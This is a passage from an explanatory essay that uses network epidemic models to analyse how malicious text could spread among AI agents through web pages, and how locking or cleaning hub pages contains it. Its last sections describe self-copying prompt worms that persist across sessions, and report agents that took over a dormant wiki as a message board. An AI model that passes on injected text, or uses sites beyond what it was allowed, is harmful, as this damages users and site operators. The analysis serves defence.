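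Whether that happens depends on when the copies arrive. Copies that arrive while the bad text is still up don't expose anyone new, though an editor would then have to remove all six copies to clean the page. Copies can arrive later if agents are in the middle of long tasks or have saved the text in their notes. If, on average, half of the five returning copies arrive after the cleaning, independently of each other, the chance that at least one does is 92%. If only a tenth do, it is 39%. Each new round would affect about ten more agents and put about five more copies on small pages, so the damage is that of a repeated broadcast.

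Even when R is high, a contaminated page may not start an outbreak. A small page has ten readers, who together write an average of 0.01 copies, so about 99 times out of 100 the text goes no further. It reaches the hub in only about one start in 200.

### Why the threshold can vanish

In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001) found that an infection can persist on some very uneven networks no matter how weakly infectious it is. They used the *SIS* (susceptible-infected-susceptible) *model*, in which each node is either healthy or infected. An infected node can infect the nodes it links to, and it eventually recovers but can be infected again. The spreading rate λ is the infection rate divided by the recovery rate.

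If all nodes have about the same number of links, the infection persists only when λ is above 1/mean(k), where k is now a node's number of links. On an uneven network, the threshold is:

**λ_c = mean(k)/mean(k²)**

Under a power law with an exponent between 2 and 3, mean(k²) grows without limit as the network gets larger, so the threshold falls towards zero. Most exponents fitted to web links are in this range, although it is disputed whether the links follow a power law.

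This is the inverse of the ratio in the formula for proportional writing. With proportional writing, R exceeds 1 when m × b exceeds mean(k)/mean(k²), so m × b corresponds to λ. In the example with one hub, for R to exceed 1, m × b would have to exceed 0.05 with even writing but only 0.0002 with proportional writing.

However, an infection without a threshold may still be extremely rare. In a network where each new node brings three links, the infected share of nodes is, in theory, about 2 × e^(−1/(3λ)) when λ is small. This share is 7% at λ = 0.1, 0.25% at λ = 0.05, and about one node in nine million at λ = 0.02. In a network of a million nodes, the last share amounts to less than one node, so the infection would die out.

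Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani wanted to explain this kind of low-level persistence in computer viruses. They analysed records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000 and found that strains typically survived for 6 to 14 months, although anti-virus software was usually available within days or weeks. The viruses rarely became common, but they didn't disappear. Models in which computers have similar numbers of links could produce that result only if every virus happened to be just above the threshold, whereas an uneven network doesn't require this coincidence.

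### How a hub becomes infected again

The formula with mean(k²) doesn't account for which nodes infect each other. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, found that in networks with fixed links, the largest hub can keep an infection going almost alone. At a spreading rate of λ, an infected hub with k neighbours infects about λk of them before it recovers, and each of these has a chance of about λ of infecting the hub again. The infection therefore sustains itself when λ²k is above 1, which means λ is above 1/√k. For a hub with 10,000 neighbours, this threshold is 0.01.

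The returning copies in the example work in a similar way, with the agents or their saved notes taking the place of the neighbours that stay infected while the hub recovers. Physicists call a long but temporary infection around one spot *metastable localization*. *Metastable Localization of Diseases in Complex Networks* (2016) simulated it in a network with nearly the same layout as the example, where every node had six links except one hub with 100. The study measured how long an infection starting at the hub lasted when λ was too low for it to persist in the rest of the network.

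Reinfection also makes R harder to interpret. In a simple reproduction number, every infection counts as a new descendant in a family tree, which fails when a node's own descendants can infect it. *Epidemic threshold for the SIS model on networks* (2009) handles this by counting a node's descendants plus the node that infected it, weighted by the chance of reinfecting that node. In the example, a similar correction would separate the five copies that return to the hub from the five that reach other pages.

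Castellano and Pastor-Satorras found a very different result for the *SIR model*, in which a recovered node stays immune. A hub can then be infected only once, so it can't act as a permanent source, and the threshold stays above zero unless the network is extremely uneven. A page is like a node in the SIS model if editors only restore an earlier version, and closer to a node in the SIR model if they also lock it or block the offending text. In the example, locking the hub after the first cleaning would work almost as well as locking it in advance. The only additional harm would come from the first round, which affects ten agents and leaves five copies on small pages.

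Castellano and Pastor-Satorras also warn that their result for fixed links has limited value for real diseases, because people's contacts change quickly. Agents' contacts change quickly too, because even the same question often leads them to different pages. A theory that averages over many possible links, such as the one behind the mean(k²) formula, may therefore describe agents better than one that assumes a fixed network.

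### Readers and writers are not the same

In the SIS model, a node with many links both catches and passes on infection more easily, because infection can cross each link in either direction. On the web, however, reading and writing are separate. A page can have a million readers and accept no contributions, or it may be a form that everybody fills in but whose entries nobody reads.

Schwartz, Cohen and colleagues (2002), in *Percolation in Directed Scale-Free Networks*, worked out what happens when links have a direction. They asked what fraction of randomly chosen nodes a network must keep for its large connected part to survive. If j is a node's number of incoming links and k its number of outgoing links, the critical fraction is:

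**q_c = mean(k)/mean(j × k)**

The critical fraction is low only if the same nodes tend to have many links of both kinds. If the two numbers are unrelated, mean(j × k) equals mean(j) × mean(k), and the critical fraction is 1/mean(k) however large the hubs are. To apply this to agents, j would stand for the writes a page receives and k for its readers. The two are then unrelated if writes are spread evenly across pages, and perfectly related if each page receives writes in proportion to its readers.

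Schwartz and colleagues applied the formula to the University of Notre Dame's web pages, which averaged 4.6 links in each direction. If the numbers of incoming and outgoing links were unrelated, mean(j × k) would have been about 21, but the measured value was about 200. This lowers the critical fraction from 0.22 to about 0.02. Tanimoto (2011), in *Epidemic thresholds in directed complex networks*, later derived the corresponding result for epidemics, showing that the threshold approaches zero when incoming and outgoing links are highly correlated.

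These numbers concern hyperlinks, so they don't establish that agents write where other agents read. But even a weak tendency to do so can be enough for spread. In the example, R reaches 1 when only about 20% of copies go to pages in proportion to readership and the rest go to pages at random.

### Protecting the hub

If nobody can write to the hub in the example and the agents write to small pages instead, R falls from 5.0 to about 0.01. If the blocked copies are lost, R falls to 0.005. Locking 100 pages at random would have only a one-in-ten chance of including the hub. If it missed the hub, R would stay at 5, or rise slightly if agents that couldn't write to the locked pages wrote to the hub instead.

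In *Immunization of complex networks* (2002), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found the same contrast on much larger networks. They simulated an SIS infection with a spreading rate of 0.25 and made some nodes permanently immune. On a network grown by preferential attachment, immunizing random nodes reduced the infection slowly and would have ended it only when every node was immune. Immunizing the most connected nodes first ended it once about 16% of all nodes were immune. On a network in which nodes had similar numbers of links, about 38% had to be immune whether they were chosen at random or by number of links.

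They also ran the simulation on a map of 6,313 parts of the real internet. Immunizing a random quarter of these parts cut the infection by less than half, but immunizing a small number of hubs ended it.

On a site with a million pages, 16% would be 160,000 pages, far more than a few popular hubs. But the share that needs protecting falls steeply as the spreading rate λ falls. The approximate formula for this network, e^(−2/(3λ)), gives about 7% at λ = 0.25, less than half of what the simulation found, but only 0.13% at λ = 0.1. Protecting hubs therefore works best against text that agents rarely pass on.

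The result is similar when readership follows the 1/rank pattern. With a million pages and proportional writing, the most popular page contributes 61% of R and the top ten 94%. Locking the top 100 lowers R by about 99%, even if agents then write the blocked copies elsewhere. Without spread, protecting even the top 1,000 pages only halved the expected reach. A broadcast from a less popular page still does damage, but text that lands there rarely spreads further.

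The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) points out that full protection requires a list of the hubs, while random immunization needs essentially no information. An imperfect list may be good enough. In *Halting viruses in scale-free networks* (2002), Dezső and Barabási studied a policy that cures infected nodes at a rate proportional to k^α, where k is a node's number of links. With α = 0, all nodes are equally likely to be cured and the epidemic threshold stays at zero. Any positive α raises the threshold above zero, even though the policy may miss some hubs and waste cures on nodes with few links.

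Their cure gives no lasting protection, so it is more like cleaning a page than locking it. Fewer cures are also needed as the policy favours hubs more. At a spreading rate of 0.75, random treatment used about 0.43 cures per node in each time step, and this number fell rapidly as α rose because fewer nodes were infected.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani doubted that anyone could organize such protection for the internet, which has no central authority. But when agents share a search backend, the company that runs it can intervene. If it stops serving a contaminated page, the page loses most of its agent readers at once, even if the page's owner does nothing.

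### Where the model departs from the web

A threshold can reach zero only on an infinitely large network, because mean(k²) is finite on any real one. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated how much this raises the threshold in *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* (2002). For a power law with an exponent of 2.5 and 10,000 nodes, the threshold is close to a tenth of what it would be if all nodes had the average number of links. Their formula puts it at about 3% of that value for a million nodes and 0.3% for a billion. Because the web is finite, its threshold is above zero but very low.

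These calculations also assume that links join nodes roughly at random. *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks* found a clear threshold in networks without random links, even though they had hubs. In these networks, a node's neighbours tend to be linked to each other, as they are on the internet, and the numbers of links at neighbouring nodes are correlated. Agents may have a similar structure, since those that work on software mostly read and write pages about software. Many of the copies they write would land on pages that already have the text, and few would reach agents that plan holidays.

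**Write permissions.** The example assumes that every affected agent writes one copy and that the hub accepts it. Most of the agents described so far return an answer to one user and publish nothing. If one affected agent in 100 posts a copy, m is 0.01 and R falls from 5.0 to 0.05. The hub may also block the write. Agents can't edit a newspaper's front page, so its w is zero and it adds nothing to R, however many agents read it. A page's contribution to R depends on w × k, the chance of receiving a write times the number of readers. A wiki page with 500 agent readers that receives 40% of all writes adds more to R than a page with 100,000 readers that receives 0.1%.

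Open platforms such as forums and wikis therefore matter more for spread than for broadcasting. A post there must still survive moderation and appear in search results before it can spread.

Some agents write for publication. If a company puts every research report that its agents produce on its website, m is 1, and the text can spread without containing an instruction to copy itself. If 40% of exposed runs repeat the text, which is within the range that Zhang and colleagues measured for deep-research systems, a page needs 2.5 reads by such agents for R to reach 1. Readership limits the spread, because each report becomes a new page that other agents may never open. This limit weakens if search engines rank such reports highly, as two ranking programs did with synthetic articles in the experiment by Yu, Kim and Kim.

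Cleaning a page faster lowers R directly, because k counts only reads that occur while the page is contaminated. If editors clean the hub ten times as fast and agents keep writing to pages as before, the hub has 1,000 readers per episode and R falls from 5.0 to about 0.5. Cleaning it five times as fast would not quite bring R below 1.

Popular pages probably have a higher k than obscure ones, because repair time on Wikipedia doesn't seem to fall as fast as readership rises. If repair time were exactly inversely proportional to readership, every page would have the same k, and it wouldn't matter whether agents wrote to popular pages or obscure ones.

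Speed matters in another way when there is more than one hub. *Collective versus hub activation of epidemic phases on networks* (2015) compares how long a hub stays infected with how long it takes to infect another hub. If infections last much longer than that, hubs keep reinfecting one another and the threshold can vanish. If hubs recover first, the infection persists only if it is strong enough to sustain itself across the whole network. For web pages, the equivalent comparison is between the time editors take to clean a popular page and the time it takes for an agent to read that page and copy the bad text to another popular page, and for the copy to appear in search results. A slow search index can therefore help, unless it also keeps serving the bad text after editors remove it from the page.

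**Correlated agents.** R is an average, so it can hide the risk that agents built on the same model may all respond to a text in the same way. Suppose a text has a 10% chance of working on a widely used model. If it works, R is 4. Otherwise it works on no model, and R is 0. The average is 0.4, which looks safe, but one such text in ten could start a growing outbreak. Averaging test results across many different models hides this risk in the same way. Correlation also helps defenders, because one update to a shared model can lower b for a large share of agents at once.

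A new model can raise b just as suddenly. In the example with even writing, R would pass 1 if the compliance rate rose from 0.1% to about 5%, which is well within the range found in separate tests of different models and kinds of text.

### Text that copies itself from agent to agent

Researchers have shown in test systems that a piece of text can make agents pass it on. Greshake and colleagues imagined such a worm in 2023, and Morris II demonstrated one in the laboratory in 2024, using a self-copying prompt that spread through applications built on language models. Prompt Infection, also from 2024, demonstrated malicious instructions passing directly between models that worked together.

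*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes both as limited to particular applications, hand-built attacks and direct messages, with no effect after a session ended. It reports a worm without these limits, whose text spreads between different agent frameworks, needs no human action and persists across sessions. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports self-propagating attacks in another agent ecosystem, also using text that remains after a session ends.

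Persistence affects R in two ways. An agent that keeps the text can write more copies, which raises m, and it can write them long after the original page is clean. The second effect matters more for a popular page, because late copies contaminate it again.

These demonstrations are stronger evidence about b and m than about the rest of the formula. In a group of agents that send each other messages, every copy has a reader, and the experimenters decide who receives what. On the open web, a copy has to reach a page that other agents retrieve. An attack that succeeds nearly every time in the lab could therefore have an R close to zero on the web if its copies end up on pages that other agents don't open.

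A different kind of program is also called an AI worm. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes software that uses a language model to plan its attacks and break into one machine after another, whereas a self-copying prompt is text that travels through a model or targets it. Such software doesn't need anyone to read a web page, so its spread depends on the weaknesses of the machines on a network and depends little on page popularity.

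Agents can also create a hub on a page that is not popular with people. In 2026, OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant wiki as a shared message board for about two months, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*.

A site like that would rank too low on a list such as Tranco to be chosen for protection, and it has few human visitors to notice and remove bad text. The operator could spot the problem in the site's logs as a sudden rise in automated reads and edits. The companies that run the agents could spot it sooner by tracking which pages their agents both read and write.
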